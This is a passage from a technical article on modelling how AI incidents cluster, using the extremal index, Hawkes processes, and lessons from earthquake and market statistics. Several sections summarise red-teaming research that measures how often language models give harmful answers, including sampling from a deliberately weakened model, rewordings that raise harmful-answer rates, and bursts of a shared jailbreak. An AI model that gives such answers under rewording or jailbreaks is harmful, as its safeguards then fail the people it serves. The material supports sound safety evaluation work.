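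For daily temperatures, with a threshold that marks a dangerously hot day, 1/θ is the expected number of hot days in a heatwave. Cai used the index to compare heatwaves in the Netherlands and Greece, with temperatures from one weather station in each country. An index of 0.25 would correspond to heatwaves with four hot days on average, and an index of 0.5 to two. A hospital planning its staffing needs to know the number of hot days per heatwave as well as per year, because successive days of heat raise the risk of death. Engineers who respond to AI incidents likewise need to know how incidents cluster as well as how many occur each year, because four in one week strain a team more than four spread over a year.

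### Forecasting failures too rare to show up in tests

AI researchers have used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that θ comes from, to predict failures too rare to appear in tests. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts and then release it to answer millions or billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tried to predict the failures of a large deployment from a small test.

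Their method starts from the fact that a language model's answers are partly random. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p. Because p is a number rather than a pass or a fail, they can learn something from a test that the model passes completely. The forecast has four steps:

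1. Estimate p for every test prompt.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier prompts.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to find the score that only one prompt in n would reach, where n is the size of the deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, in which the logarithm of that share falls roughly linearly at the far end of many distributions.

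Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024. They generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the scores. In most of these tests, p was the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses responses that give the same information in other words.

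Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate the chance that a model gives any harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activity to make a less safe version, collect answers from that version, and use another model to classify which are harmful. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the altered one, so an answer that the original would give a thousandth as often counts for a thousandth as much. This matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

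Their results show that testing one answer per prompt can miss many harmful answers. They gave 313 harmful requests to several small open models. When they took only the most predictable answer to each request, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

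Small changes in wording also made a large difference. Angell and colleagues asked another model to reword 309 of the requests 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest rewording.

### Where the forecasts assume independence

Both papers multiply probabilities over queries. Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one failure in a deployment, which they call aggregate risk, as

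1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The multiplication is reasonable if every query starts a fresh conversation, because the model then samples each answer separately. It would be wrong for an agent that carries its earlier errors forward. To forecast the values of p, Jones and colleagues also assume that users' queries are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Real queries often violate this assumption. For example, when someone posts a successful jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, many people may try it on the same day.

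Angell and colleagues make the same assumption when they forecast the worst query in a deployment. If G(t) is the chance that one query's risk is no higher than t, they calculate the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds t as

1 − G(t)^n.

The forecast was tested on the 7,725 reworded requests, with a random 30% as the test set and the remaining 70% as the deployment. The predictions were accurate, but random selection removes any clustering in time. It also put differently worded versions of nearly all 309 original requests in both sets. The test therefore could not show how well the forecast handles a burst of similar queries or a new topic.

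If the queries arrive in a stationary stream with extremal index θ, the correction is to replace n with nθ:

1 − G(t)^(nθ).

If θ is 0.25, the riskiest of 100,000 queries should look like the riskiest of 25,000 independent ones. For the method of Jones and colleagues, this means reading the fitted line at n = 25,000 instead of 100,000.

The correction can matter more for the chance of any failure. Angell and colleagues mention a model that receives a million queries a day, each with at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. They correctly conclude that it would produce at least one harmful answer a day on average, and this holds with or without clustering. Suppose the average is exactly one:

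| With one expected failure a day | θ = 1 | θ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any failure | 63% | 22% |
| Average number on days with a failure | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Clean days in a 30-day month | 11 | 23 |

The first row is 1 − exp(−θ), and the second is the average number of failures, which is one, divided by that chance. The table assumes that each cluster ends within a day. A developer who ignored clustering would overestimate the chance of a failure on the first day and read too much into a few days without failures, as with the coding agent's quiet quarter. For larger deployments, at least one failure becomes likely with or without clustering. With ten expected failures, the chance of at least one is almost 100% if they are independent and 92% if θ is 0.25.

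Repeated queries cluster failures only if some queries are much riskier than others. If people send the same prompt eight times and it fails one time in a million, it will hardly ever fail twice. Suppose instead that once every four days, on average, someone discovers a prompt that causes a failure half the time, and eight people try it. The average is still one failure a day, but the failures come in groups of about four and θ is about 0.25. The rewordings that raised Phi-4's risk from one in a million to 19% suggest that risk can be this uneven.

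A developer could estimate θ for such failures before any of them happened. The developer would calculate risk scores for blocks of consecutive queries, keep them in the order they arrived, and apply the runs or intervals method to the highest scores. A million scored queries would contain 1,000 in the top 0.1%, far more than the 80 events that the test for choosing a threshold needs. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment as a warning sign. However, θ can change with the threshold. If moderately risky queries arrive singly while the most dangerous ones come in bursts from a shared jailbreak, the estimate would be too high.

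### Changes in use, large clusters and causes

θ does not correct for a change in what users ask. If a developer opens a model to a new group whose queries are ten times as risky, the expected number of failures rises from one a day to ten, and an index estimated from the old users gives no warning of this. Jones and colleagues did not study such changes. They suggest building test sets from past queries or a small trial release, but note that attackers may adapt to the model and that people may start using it in new settings.

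A change in use can also distort the estimate of θ. Suppose an agent has a 1-in-30 chance of an incident each day in the first half of the year and a 1-in-3 chance in the second half, independently of other days. The intervals formula would typically give about 0.25, as if incidents came in clusters of four, because it mixes long waits from the first half with short ones from the second. An operator should therefore estimate θ separately for periods with different models, users or amounts of use.

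The extremal index also reflects only the average cluster size. The coding agent's two patterns with dispersion indices of 7 and 77 both have a θ of 0.25, because their clusters average 4 incidents. An operator setting reserves therefore also has to estimate how much cluster sizes vary, which takes more clusters than estimating θ does.

We also cannot tell from θ why incidents cluster. The three groups in the twelve-incident log could come from three faulty updates, or from three errors that an agent saved in its notes and repeated. Each method in the table would give the same estimates in both cases because the incident dates would be the same.

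## The Hawkes process, a model of events that raise the chance of more events

The Hawkes process explains clustering, which the extremal index only measures, by assuming that earlier incidents trigger later ones. The statistician Alan Hawkes introduced the model in *Spectra of some self-exciting and mutually exciting point processes* (Hawkes, 1971). Seismologists soon used it to model aftershocks, and it later became popular in finance. Fitting it to an incident log gives estimates of how many incidents arise on their own, how many more each incident triggers, and how long the raised risk lasts.

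### The intensity after an incident

The model gives the intensity as a background rate plus a contribution from every past incident:

λ(t) = μ + n·h(t − t₁) + n·h(t − t₂) + …

- λ(t) is the intensity at time t, the incident rate given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is the background rate, the rate of incidents that no earlier incident triggered.
- t₁, t₂ and so on are the times of the incidents before t.
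- n is the branching ratio, the average number of further incidents that one incident triggers directly.
- h is the kernel, which spreads those n incidents over the time that follows. The total area under it is 1.

If n is zero, only the background rate remains and the model is a Poisson process. The most common kernel is exponential:

h(s) = exp(−s/d) / d,

where s is the time since the incident and d is the average delay before an incident that it triggers.

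Suppose the coding agent has a background rate of 3 incidents a year, a branching ratio of 0.75 and an average delay of one week. An incident then adds 0.75 a week, or 39 a year, to the intensity. An incident after a long quiet period therefore raises the intensity from 3 to 42 a year. If no more incidents occur, the intensity falls to about 17 a year after one week and to 3.7 after four. The chance of another incident within a week of the first is 41%, compared with less than 6% in a week that follows a long quiet period.

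### Clusters as family trees

In *A cluster process representation of a self-exciting process* (1974), Hawkes and Oakes proved that the same model describes a population of immigrants and their descendants. The immigrants are background incidents, which arrive independently at rate μ. Each incident, whether background or triggered, has a number of direct offspring that follows a Poisson distribution with mean n. A cluster is one background incident and all its descendants. If n is 0.75, an incident directly triggers no others 47% of the time, one 35% of the time and two or more 17% of the time.

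The family tree gives the average cluster size. A background incident has n children on average, n² grandchildren, n³ great-grandchildren and so on. If n is below 1, the total is

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n).

Clusters start at rate μ, so the average incident rate is μ/(1 − n). For the coding agent, the average cluster has 4 incidents and the average rate is 12 a year. Three of those 12 are background incidents, and the other 9 descend from earlier ones. So n is also the share of incidents that earlier incidents triggered, as Laub, Taimre and Pollett (2015) point out in *Hawkes Processes*.

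The variance of the cluster size follows from the compound Poisson formula for clustered counts. A cluster consists of its first incident plus a smaller family tree for each direct offspring. The number of those trees is Poisson with mean n, and each has the same mean size m and variance v as the whole cluster. Therefore

v = n(v + m²), which gives v = n/(1 − n)³.

The long-run dispersion index is m + v/m, as before, and simplifies to

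D = 1/(1 − n)².

For the coding agent, v is 48 and the index is 16. A year with 12 incidents has an effective sample size of 12/16, or 0.75, so it gives a less precise estimate of the long-run rate than a single independent incident would.

An operator can reduce incidents by lowering either the background rate μ or n, but only lowering n also reduces the index. Halving μ would halve the agent's incidents to 6 a year but leave the index at 16. Lowering n from 0.75 to 0.5, perhaps by responding faster, would also give 6 incidents a year and would cut the index to 4.

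### Why triggering produces larger clusters

The geometric clusters described earlier also averaged 4 incidents and arrived 3 times a year, but their dispersion index was only 7. The difference comes from the spread of cluster sizes. In a Hawkes process, sizes follow the Borel distribution, in which the chance of exactly k incidents is

exp(−nk) × (nk)^(k−1) / k!.

The table compares the two. Its last two rows treat each cluster as falling within one year.

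| | Geometric clusters | Hawkes clusters, n = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Average incidents a year | 12 | 12 |
| Average cluster size | 4 | 4 |
| Long-run dispersion index | 7 | 16 |
| Clusters with only one incident | 25% | 47% |
| Clusters with more than 20 incidents | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| Chance of more than 24 incidents in a year | 10% | 13% |
| Chance of more than 48 incidents in a year | 0.3% | 2.8% |

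A geometric cluster has the same 1-in-4 chance of ending after every incident, however long it is. In a Hawkes cluster, one incident can trigger several others, and the cluster ends only when every branch has died out, so a Hawkes cluster with many recent incidents is unlikely to stop soon. Nearly half of Hawkes clusters contain only one incident, but the few that branch early can become very large. At 3 clusters a year, a Hawkes cluster with more than 20 incidents occurs about once in 11 years, compared with about once a century for a geometric cluster.

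*On the Cluster Duration Distribution of the Markovian Hawkes Process* (Daw and Goel, 2026) gives the first exact formula for the average time from a cluster's first incident to its last, for the exponential kernel. For the coding agent, the formula gives about 1.8 weeks. That average includes single incidents, which count as clusters with a duration of zero. Clusters with at least two incidents last about 3.4 weeks on average.

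A quarter is free of incidents only if no new cluster starts and no old one is still producing incidents. With an average cluster duration of 0.034 years, the chance of this is about exp(−3 × (0.25 + 0.034)), or 43%, compared with the earlier figure of 47% for clusters that end within days. The heavier tail therefore barely affects how reassuring a clean record should be, but it makes a year with more than 48 incidents about ten times as likely.

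### As the branching ratio approaches one

Small changes in n have large effects when n is already high. With a background rate of 3 a year:

| Branching ratio n | Incidents a year | Average cluster size | Long-run dispersion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 100 | 10,000 |

An operator who estimates n at 0.90 when it is 0.95 will expect half the true number of incidents. Near n = 1, the intensity also has no typical level. *Field master equation theory of the self-excited Hawkes process* (Kanazawa and Sornette, 2020) shows that the intensity there follows a power-law distribution up to a cut-off, so very high intensities are much more common than they would be with an exponential tail. The cut-off moves towards infinity as n approaches 1.

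When the branching ratio is exactly 1, every cluster eventually dies out, but the average cluster size is infinite. The expected intensity keeps rising as long as background incidents arrive, so there is no stable long-run rate to estimate.

When the branching ratio n is above 1, some clusters never die out. If n is 1.2, about 69% of clusters still end on their own, so an operator could see several small clusters in a row and conclude that the system is safe. The other 31% keep growing, and with an average delay of one week, their incident rate eventually doubles about every three and a half weeks. In practice, growth stops when someone intervenes or no agents are left to affect, so a branching ratio above 1 can describe only the early part of an outbreak.

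### Several systems that trigger one another

The model extends to several systems by giving each pair its own branching ratio. These ratios form a matrix, and Laub and colleagues state that its spectral radius must be below 1 for the model to be stable. The same quantity determined whether a false claim would keep spreading through a team of agents.

Suppose each incident in one of two coding agents triggers an average of 0.5 further incidents in the same agent and 0.3 in the other. The spectral radius is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the average cluster has 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 incidents across the two agents. If the company tests each agent alone, it will measure a branching ratio of 0.5 and expect an average cluster of 2. If each agent has a background rate of 3 incidents a year, each would average 6 incidents a year when separated and 15 when connected. The dispersion index of their combined count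 would be 25 when connected, compared with 4 when separated.

Adding a third agent with the same links would raise the spectral radius to 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1. The group of three would then be unstable, even though each agent is stable alone and each pair is stable.

The spectral radius can understate how far failures spread when triggering runs in one direction, as in the one-way chain of agents. Suppose each incident in an agent that writes code directly triggers an average of 3 incidents in an agent that deploys it, but incidents in the deploying agent trigger none in the writing agent. If each agent also has a branching ratio of 0.5 within itself, the spectral radius is only 0.5. One background incident in the writing agent leads to an average of 2 incidents there, including the original, and these directly trigger an average of 6 in the deploying agent. Those 6 trigger more within the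 deploying agent, bringing its average to 12 and the average cluster size to 14.

Measuring all the links takes a lot of data because the number of ratios grows with the square of the number of systems. Twenty agents, for example, have 400 ratios. Laub and colleagues note that many researchers therefore look for models in which most of the links are zero.

### Estimating the parameters

A quick estimate of n needs only incident counts. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, rearranged the formula for the dispersion index to get

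n ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance).

The counting window has to be much longer than the delays between incidents, or the count will cut clusters into pieces and the estimate will be too low. An exact formula for the variance, which Laub and colleagues give, shows how much this matters for the coding agent, whose true branching ratio is 0.75:

| Counting window | Dispersion index | Estimate of n |
|---|---|---|
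| One day | 1.3 | 0.11 |
| One week | 2.7 | 0.39 |
| One month | 6.8 | 0.62 |
| One quarter | 11.6 | 0.71 |
| One year | 14.8 | 0.74 |

These values hold for an unlimited record. Dividing a real record into long windows gives few counts, which makes the variance hard to estimate. Hardiman and Bouchaud recommend a window long enough to contain most of the correlation between incidents but short enough to give many separate counts.

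If the exact incident times are available, the standard method is maximum likelihood, which finds the values of μ, n and d that make the observed times most probable. Cut the record into very short slices, as in the derivation of the Poisson formula. Each slice with an incident contributes its intensity, and the slices without one together contribute exp(−Λ), where Λ is the intensity added up over the whole record. Taking logarithms gives

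ln λ(t₁) + ln λ(t₂) + … + ln λ(t_k) − Λ.

The logarithms favour a high intensity at the moments when incidents occurred, and the last term penalises a high intensity at all other times.

For the twelve-incident log used to estimate the extremal index, the best fit with an exponential kernel has n at about 0.72, an average delay of 1.8 days and a background rate of 3.4 a year. The observed dates are more than a million times as probable under this model as under the best-fitting Poisson process. But the 95% confidence interval for n runs from about 0.3 to 1.3, so the operator could not tell whether the system was stable.

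Laub, Taimre and Pollett warn that with small samples the estimates can be substantially biased and depend heavily on the choice of kernel. The fitting procedure can also stop at values that fit better than nearby ones but are not the best overall. Because of problems like these, researchers have disagreed for years about the branching ratios of financial markets.

### Simulating incidents

Simulation answers questions that have no simple formula, such as the chance that an agent has 10 incidents in its worst month. The family tree gives a recipe:

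1. Draw the times of the background incidents from a Poisson process with rate μ.
2. Give each incident a random number of direct offspring, from a Poisson distribution with mean n.
3. Place each of them after its parent, with a random delay from the kernel.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the new incidents until no more appear.

Across thousands of simulated years, the share that contain a bad enough month is an estimate of the chance of such a month in a given year. The simulation should begin well before the period of interest so that it includes clusters already under way when that period starts.

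Step 4 is easy to get wrong. Laub and colleagues report that a version in the 2015 tutorial produced offspring only for the background incidents, and that two later publications repeated the error. For the coding agent, the error would give an average of 5.25 incidents a year instead of 12. Comparing the simulated average with μ/(1 − n) reveals it.

### Checking whether the model fits

Maximum likelihood finds the best-fitting Hawkes model for a log, even if no Hawkes model describes the log well. The usual check, called time rescaling, replaces each incident's time with the model's total intensity up to that time. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) compares this to a clock that stretches busy periods and compresses quiet ones. If the model is right, the rescaled incidents form a Poisson process with rate 1, so the waits between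 them are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1.

In the twelve-incident log, the fitted model rescales the one-day wait between the first two incidents to 0.31 and the 126-day wait after the first cluster to 2.5. Both are ordinary values for an exponential distribution with mean 1. The best Poisson model would rescale the same waits to 0.03 and 4.1, which shows that waits so short or so long are unlikely under that model. A statistical test, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, then compares all the rescaled waits with the exponential distribution.

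This check passes too many models if the analyst ignores the uncertainty in the fitted values, because those values were fitted to the same data, including its quirks. Baars, Can and Laeven (2025), in *Asymptotically distribution-free goodness-of-fit testing for point processes*, measured a related effect in 500 simulated records from a true Hawkes process. A test at the 5% level should have rejected the Hawkes model for about 25 of them by chance. Versions that ignored the uncertainty rejected it for none or one, and tests this lenient also miss models that are wrong. A corrected test rejected it for between 20 and 39, depending on the version and the length of the record.

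*Hawkes Processes with Variable Length Memory* (2025) explains that testing a model on the data used to fit it tends to make the fit look too good, while testing it on an independent record tends to make the fit look too bad. It recommends repeated tests on random subsets of many records, but an operator with a single short log cannot run them.

### How quickly the influence fades

The kernel determines when triggered incidents occur, but it doesn't affect the average cluster size or the long-run dispersion index. The exponential kernel is popular partly because it makes calculation fast. One number can store the whole influence of past incidents, shrinking steadily between incidents and jumping at each one. Most other kernels require comparing every pair of incidents.

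The main alternative is a power-law kernel, which seismologists use because aftershocks can continue for years. One version is

h(s) = (1/c) × (1 + s/c)^(−2).

With the power-law kernel, c equal to one week and n at 0.75, an incident also raises the coding agent's intensity to 14 times background at first. But after ten weeks, 9% of the incident's direct offspring are still to come on average, compared with about one in 22,000 with the exponential kernel. After a year, almost 2% are still to come with the power-law kernel.

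For AI systems, the right kernel shape depends on how a failure's influence persists. An exponential kernel might suit errors in a working context that an agent clears every few days. A false entry in a permanent customer file could cause another failure whenever someone opens it, so its kernel needs a longer tail. Failures that training rewards might not spread until the developer releases the next model, so their kernel would start near zero and peak later.

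A long tail also makes n harder to measure. When Hardiman and Bouchaud simulated a power-law process with n at 0.99, their estimate rose so slowly with the length of the counting window that halving the gap between the estimate and 1 took a window about seven times as long. An operator who assumes a short kernel may mistake late offspring for new background incidents and underestimate how many others each incident triggers.

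### Giving severe incidents more influence

The basic model gives every incident the same branching ratio, but a leaked administrator password will probably trigger more incidents than a formatting error. Statisticians handle this by attaching a "mark" to each event, such as an earthquake's magnitude or an incident's severity, and letting the branching ratio depend on it.

Suppose 90% of the coding agent's incidents are minor and trigger 0.5 others on average, while 10% are severe and trigger 3. If severity is random and independent of what came before, the overall branching ratio is

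0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.75.

The average rate is still 12 incidents a year and the average cluster still has 4. But clusters average 13 incidents when the first is severe and 3 when it is minor, and the dispersion index rises from 16 to 25. Severe incidents are a tenth of the total but directly trigger 40% of the offspring. If the company could contain severe incidents so that each triggered no more than a minor one does on average, n would fall to 0.5 and the incident rate would halve.

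### Pauses, repairs and shared shocks

In the basic model, an incident can only raise the intensity, but operators often pause an agent after an incident, which lowers the rate for a while. Laub, Taimre and Pollett compare this kind of process to speeding tickets, since a driver who has just received one may drive more carefully. Statisticians can let incidents lower the intensity if they keep it from falling below zero. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Hawkes Processes with self-excitation or inhibition* (2021) shows how to fit such a model, and time rescaling works for it too. The simple formulas for cluster size and dispersion don't apply, because incidents no longer form independent family trees.

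The model also cannot represent lasting repairs, because the intensity returns to the same background rate after every cluster, even if engineers have fixed the cause. In *Renewal Hawkes Processes*, Cui, Zhang and Zhu (2025) let the background rate restart after maintenance, and use this to choose how often to replace equipment whose failures cascade. In their models, maintenance does not cancel triggering that is already under way. Similarly, restoring an older version of an AI model may remove a fault without correcting the false entries that the faulty version left in customers' files.

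Shared causes are the hardest of the model's omissions to deal with. Hawkes noted in his original paper that a self-exciting process can have the same variance and correlations as a process whose rate varies randomly for outside reasons, so the mean and variance of incident counts cannot show which of the two produced a log. For example, if faulty updates caused the geometric clusters with an index of 7, and no incident triggered another, the quick formula would still give a branching ratio of 0.62.

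The full pattern of incident times contains more information, but using it can require a very long record. Baars and colleagues simulated a process in which outside shocks temporarily raised the rate of events but events never triggered one another, then tested whether a Hawkes model fitted. Their corrected tests rejected this wrong model in only 5% to 9% of records with roughly 5,000 events, hardly more than chance, and in 52% to 84% of records with roughly 50,000.

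Some models include both causes. *Hawkes process with a diffusion-driven baseline* (2025) lets the background rate drift at random, and *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) adds shocks from newly published software vulnerabilities. The cyber model's fit depended on which of three databases supplied the vulnerabilities, with p-values of 0.048, 0.051 and 0.17. The first fit therefore failed at a 5% cut-off and the second passed, although the two were almost equally good.

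An AI operator may find it easier to separate the causes by collecting other evidence than by fitting a more complicated model to the same dates. Records of model updates can reveal shared shocks, and records of the files and messages an agent read can link one incident to another.

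## What earthquakes, defaults and bank losses taught about fitting these models

Researchers in other fields have fitted Hawkes processes to far longer records than any AI operator has. Seismologists use them to forecast aftershocks. Economists have used them to study how much trading triggers more trading and whether one bankruptcy leads to others, and analysts at banks and insurers have tried them on IT outages and data breaches. These researchers have often disagreed about the branching ratio, even when studying the same events. The disagreements often came from undetected events, a shifting background rate or event definitions that led to double counting, and AI incident logs can have all three problems.

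### How seismologists model aftershocks

The standard aftershock model is ETAS, short for epidemic-type aftershock sequence, which the statistician Yosihiko Ogata set out in 1988. It is a Hawkes process in which larger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks. Sornette and Werner (2005), in *Apparent Clustering and Apparent Background Earthquakes Biased by Undetected Seismicity*, build it from three laws:

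- **Size.** The number of earthquakes above magnitude m is proportional to 10^(−bm), with b close to 1. Each step up the magnitude scale is therefore about ten times rarer.
- **Productivity.** An earthquake of magnitude m directly triggers k × 10^(α(m − m₀)) others on average, where m₀ is the smallest magnitude that can trigger anything.
- **Timing.** Direct aftershocks become rarer according to the Omori law, a power-law kernel.

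Together these give the intensity

λ(t) = μ + k·10^(α(m₁ − m₀))·h(t − t₁) + k·10^(α(m₂ − m₀))·h(t − t₂) + …

If α is also close to 1, a magnitude 6 earthquake triggers ten times as many others as a magnitude 5, but magnitude 6 earthquakes are a tenth as common. Small earthquakes as a group then trigger as many others as large ones do.

ETAS can only give the probability that one earthquake triggered another. This is the first earthquake's contribution to the intensity at the moment of the second, divided by the total intensity at that moment. The same calculation works for AI incidents. One week after an isolated incident, the coding agent in the earlier Hawkes example has an intensity of about 17 a year, of which 3 come from the background rate. If a second incident occurs then, there is a 17% chance that it arose on its own and an 83% chance that the first one triggered it.

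### Declustering methods disagree

The hazard models engineers use to estimate how often damaging earthquakes will occur usually assume that earthquakes are independent. Seismologists therefore decluster the record first, by sorting earthquakes into clusters and keeping only the mainshock from each.

In *The Effect of Declustering on the Size Distribution of Mainshocks*, Mizrahi, Nandan and Wiemer (2020) applied several common declustering methods to the same record of California earthquakes since 1980. Some methods remove all other earthquakes inside a window of space and time around each large one. Another measures how close each earthquake is to its nearest neighbour, and others use the ETAS probabilities. The method that kept the most mainshocks kept 6.1 times as many as the one that kept the fewest.

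No one can say which method of removing aftershocks is right, because there is no independent record of which earthquakes are aftershocks. Seismologists can check whether the remaining earthquakes look like a Poisson process, but a method that removes too many can still pass that test. One widely used method left some clusters clearly visible.

Declustering also distorted the size distribution of the remaining earthquakes. Most methods keep the largest earthquake in each cluster, so they mainly discard small ones, which lowered b by up to 30%. With b at 1, magnitude 7 earthquakes are 1,000 times rarer than magnitude 4, but with b at 0.7 they appear only about 126 times rarer. Mizrahi and colleagues found a similar drop in 2,000 simulated records in which mainshocks and aftershocks had the same size distribution, so the methods themselves caused at least part of the drop. An AI operator who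 keeps only the worst incident from each cluster will exaggerate the share of severe incidents in the same way.

These differences do not always matter for the final decision. Mizrahi and colleagues cite a study of Istanbul in which the choice of method changed the estimated peak shaking by up to 20%, and Swiss studies in which the effect was often negligible. They also note that the accuracy of a mainshock forecast depends on how someone declustered the record. A forecast of all earthquakes avoids this problem because anyone can compare it with the raw record.

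### Undetected earthquakes hide triggering

Seismographs miss many small earthquakes, and some of those trigger larger ones. An earthquake whose trigger went undetected looks like a background event. Sornette and Werner worked out how far this lowers the apparent branching ratio. When α equals b,

apparent n = true n × (m_max − m_d) / (m_max − m₀),

where m_max is the largest possible magnitude and m_d is the smallest that the network reliably detects.

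They applied their method to an estimate that 55% of California earthquakes above magnitude 3 were aftershocks. With a maximum magnitude of 8.5 and a smallest triggering magnitude of 1.2, the fraction in the formula is 5.5/7.3, or about 0.75, and the true share of triggered earthquakes is near 75%. About 20 of every 100 recorded earthquakes looked like background events but were triggered by smaller earthquakes that no one recorded. The apparent background rate was therefore nearly twice the true one.

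The size of the correction is uncertain because no one can observe m₀ directly. Sornette and Werner estimated m₀ in four ways, and when they corrected another published estimate of 45%, their estimates of the true value ranged from 45% to 80%.

Undetected AI incidents can have the same effect. Suppose the coding agent's true branching ratio is 0.75, but its operator notices only half of the incidents, at random. Only 37.5% of the recorded incidents will have a recorded direct trigger, so an investigator who traces each one back to its immediate cause will miss half of the triggering. The quick formula based on the variance of counts is less sensitive to missing incidents. The dispersion index falls from 16 to 8.5 and the estimate of n from 0.75 to 0.66, because related incidents still cluster in time even when some links between them are missing.

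Detection can also change after an incident. Earthquake records are least complete just after a large earthquake, when small ones are hardest to detect. By contrast, AI operators often search their logs most thoroughly after an incident, so they may find unrelated failures they would otherwise have missed. This makes triggering look stronger than it is.

### Testing forecasts on future earthquakes

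Seismologists also test their models on earthquakes that have not yet happened, through the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international project that collects forecasts under common rules. *EarthquakeNPP* (2024) describes one version of the test, in which a model simulates the next 24 hours 10,000 times at the start of each day. Researchers then check whether the number, locations and magnitudes of the real earthquakes fall within the simulated range.

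In *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues evaluated over 50,000 next-day forecasts from 27 models that ran automatically between August 2007 and August 2018, a period with 597 earthquakes of at least magnitude 3.95. About 95% of the models were consistent with the observed magnitudes and two-thirds with the locations, but only about a quarter with the number of earthquakes. Early results from the same project, in *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of One-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California* (2023), showed that most models predicted too many earthquakes, especially in quiet periods. Seismologists had the most difficulty forecasting the number of events, which is usually what an AI operator most wants to forecast.

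A newer model, UCERF3-ETAS, combines aftershock triggering with a map of California's known faults. Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2026), in *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts*, found that it improved on the 27 older models in most periods. Its advantage over models that assume less about how clusters develop disappeared or reversed during swarms. The researchers ran the model after the earthquakes had happened, so this test was less strict than the earlier one. *Evaluation of 10 Years of UCERF3-ETAS Next-day Forecasts* found that the model's daily counts were mostly consistent with the record, except during a 2014 swarm in Nevada.

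A swarm is a burst of earthquakes with no clear mainshock, and seismologists often attribute it to an outside cause such as moving fluids or slow slip along a fault. It resembles a cluster of AI incidents with a shared cause. In ETAS, only triggering can produce a burst, so a model that forecasts aftershocks well can still fail when a cluster has an outside cause.

### The dispute over market feedback

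Finance researchers disagreed about whether markets have a branching ratio close to 1. If they do, nearly all price changes are reactions to earlier price changes rather than direct reactions to outside news.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the E-mini future, a heavily traded contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. They fitted an exponential kernel to 24 million price changes, in windows of 10 to 30 minutes. The share of changes they attributed to outside information fell from 70% in 1998 to less than 30% from 2007 onward, so n rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7. They linked the rise to automated trading.

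In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013) studied the same contract with a power-law kernel and two-month windows, and found n close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011. They argued that traders' reactions had become faster, not more numerous. In 1998, many reactions came more than half an hour after the price change that caused them, so a 30-minute window missed them. To test this, they simulated a market in which n was always 1 but reactions sped up over the years. When they applied the 2012 method to the simulation, the estimates were below 1 and rose steadily, much like the published results.

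Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied with a simulation in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*. They generated 14 years of price changes that never triggered one another, so the true branching ratio was zero, and matched each day's average rate to that of the same day in the real market. When they fitted a power-law Hawkes model to two-month windows, as Hardiman and colleagues had done, the estimated ratio stayed close to 1 for almost the whole period.

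### How a shifting rate looks like triggering

If a model has a constant background rate, it can explain a busy period only through triggering. Suppose an AI agent's incidents are independent, but it averages 4 a month in half of the months and 12 in the other half, perhaps because people use it more. The mean is 8. The variance is 24, of which 8 is ordinary Poisson variation and 16 comes from the changing rate. The dispersion index is 3, and the quick formula gives

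n ≈ 1 − 1/√3 = 0.42,

although the true value is zero.

A larger log makes this error worse. If the operator also counts minor alerts, and the log then holds 100 times as many events, the monthly averages are 400 and 1,200. The dispersion index rises to 201 and the estimate of n to 0.93. As counts grow, Poisson variation shrinks relative to the average, but the rate still changes threefold. This helps explain why market data, with thousands of events a day, can easily give a false estimate of n near 1.

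Small shifts can also inflate the fitted branching ratio. Filimonov and Sornette joined two simulated records with the same branching ratio, 0.5, but background rates that differed by 40%. The fitted ratio for the combined record was 0.9. When they joined records with ratios of 0.5 and 0.3, the fitted ratio was 0.8, higher than either.

They also found other sources of error:

- **The wrong kernel.** Fitting one type of power-law kernel to data from another could raise the estimate by 0.2 or more, enough to make a true value of about 0.8 look like 1. The two kernels had the same long tail and differed mainly at short delays.
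- **Unusually long gaps.** Replacing 1% of the gaps between events with gaps twice as long as the longest one raised an estimate of 0.7 to 0.98 with a power-law kernel. An exponential kernel was hardly affected.
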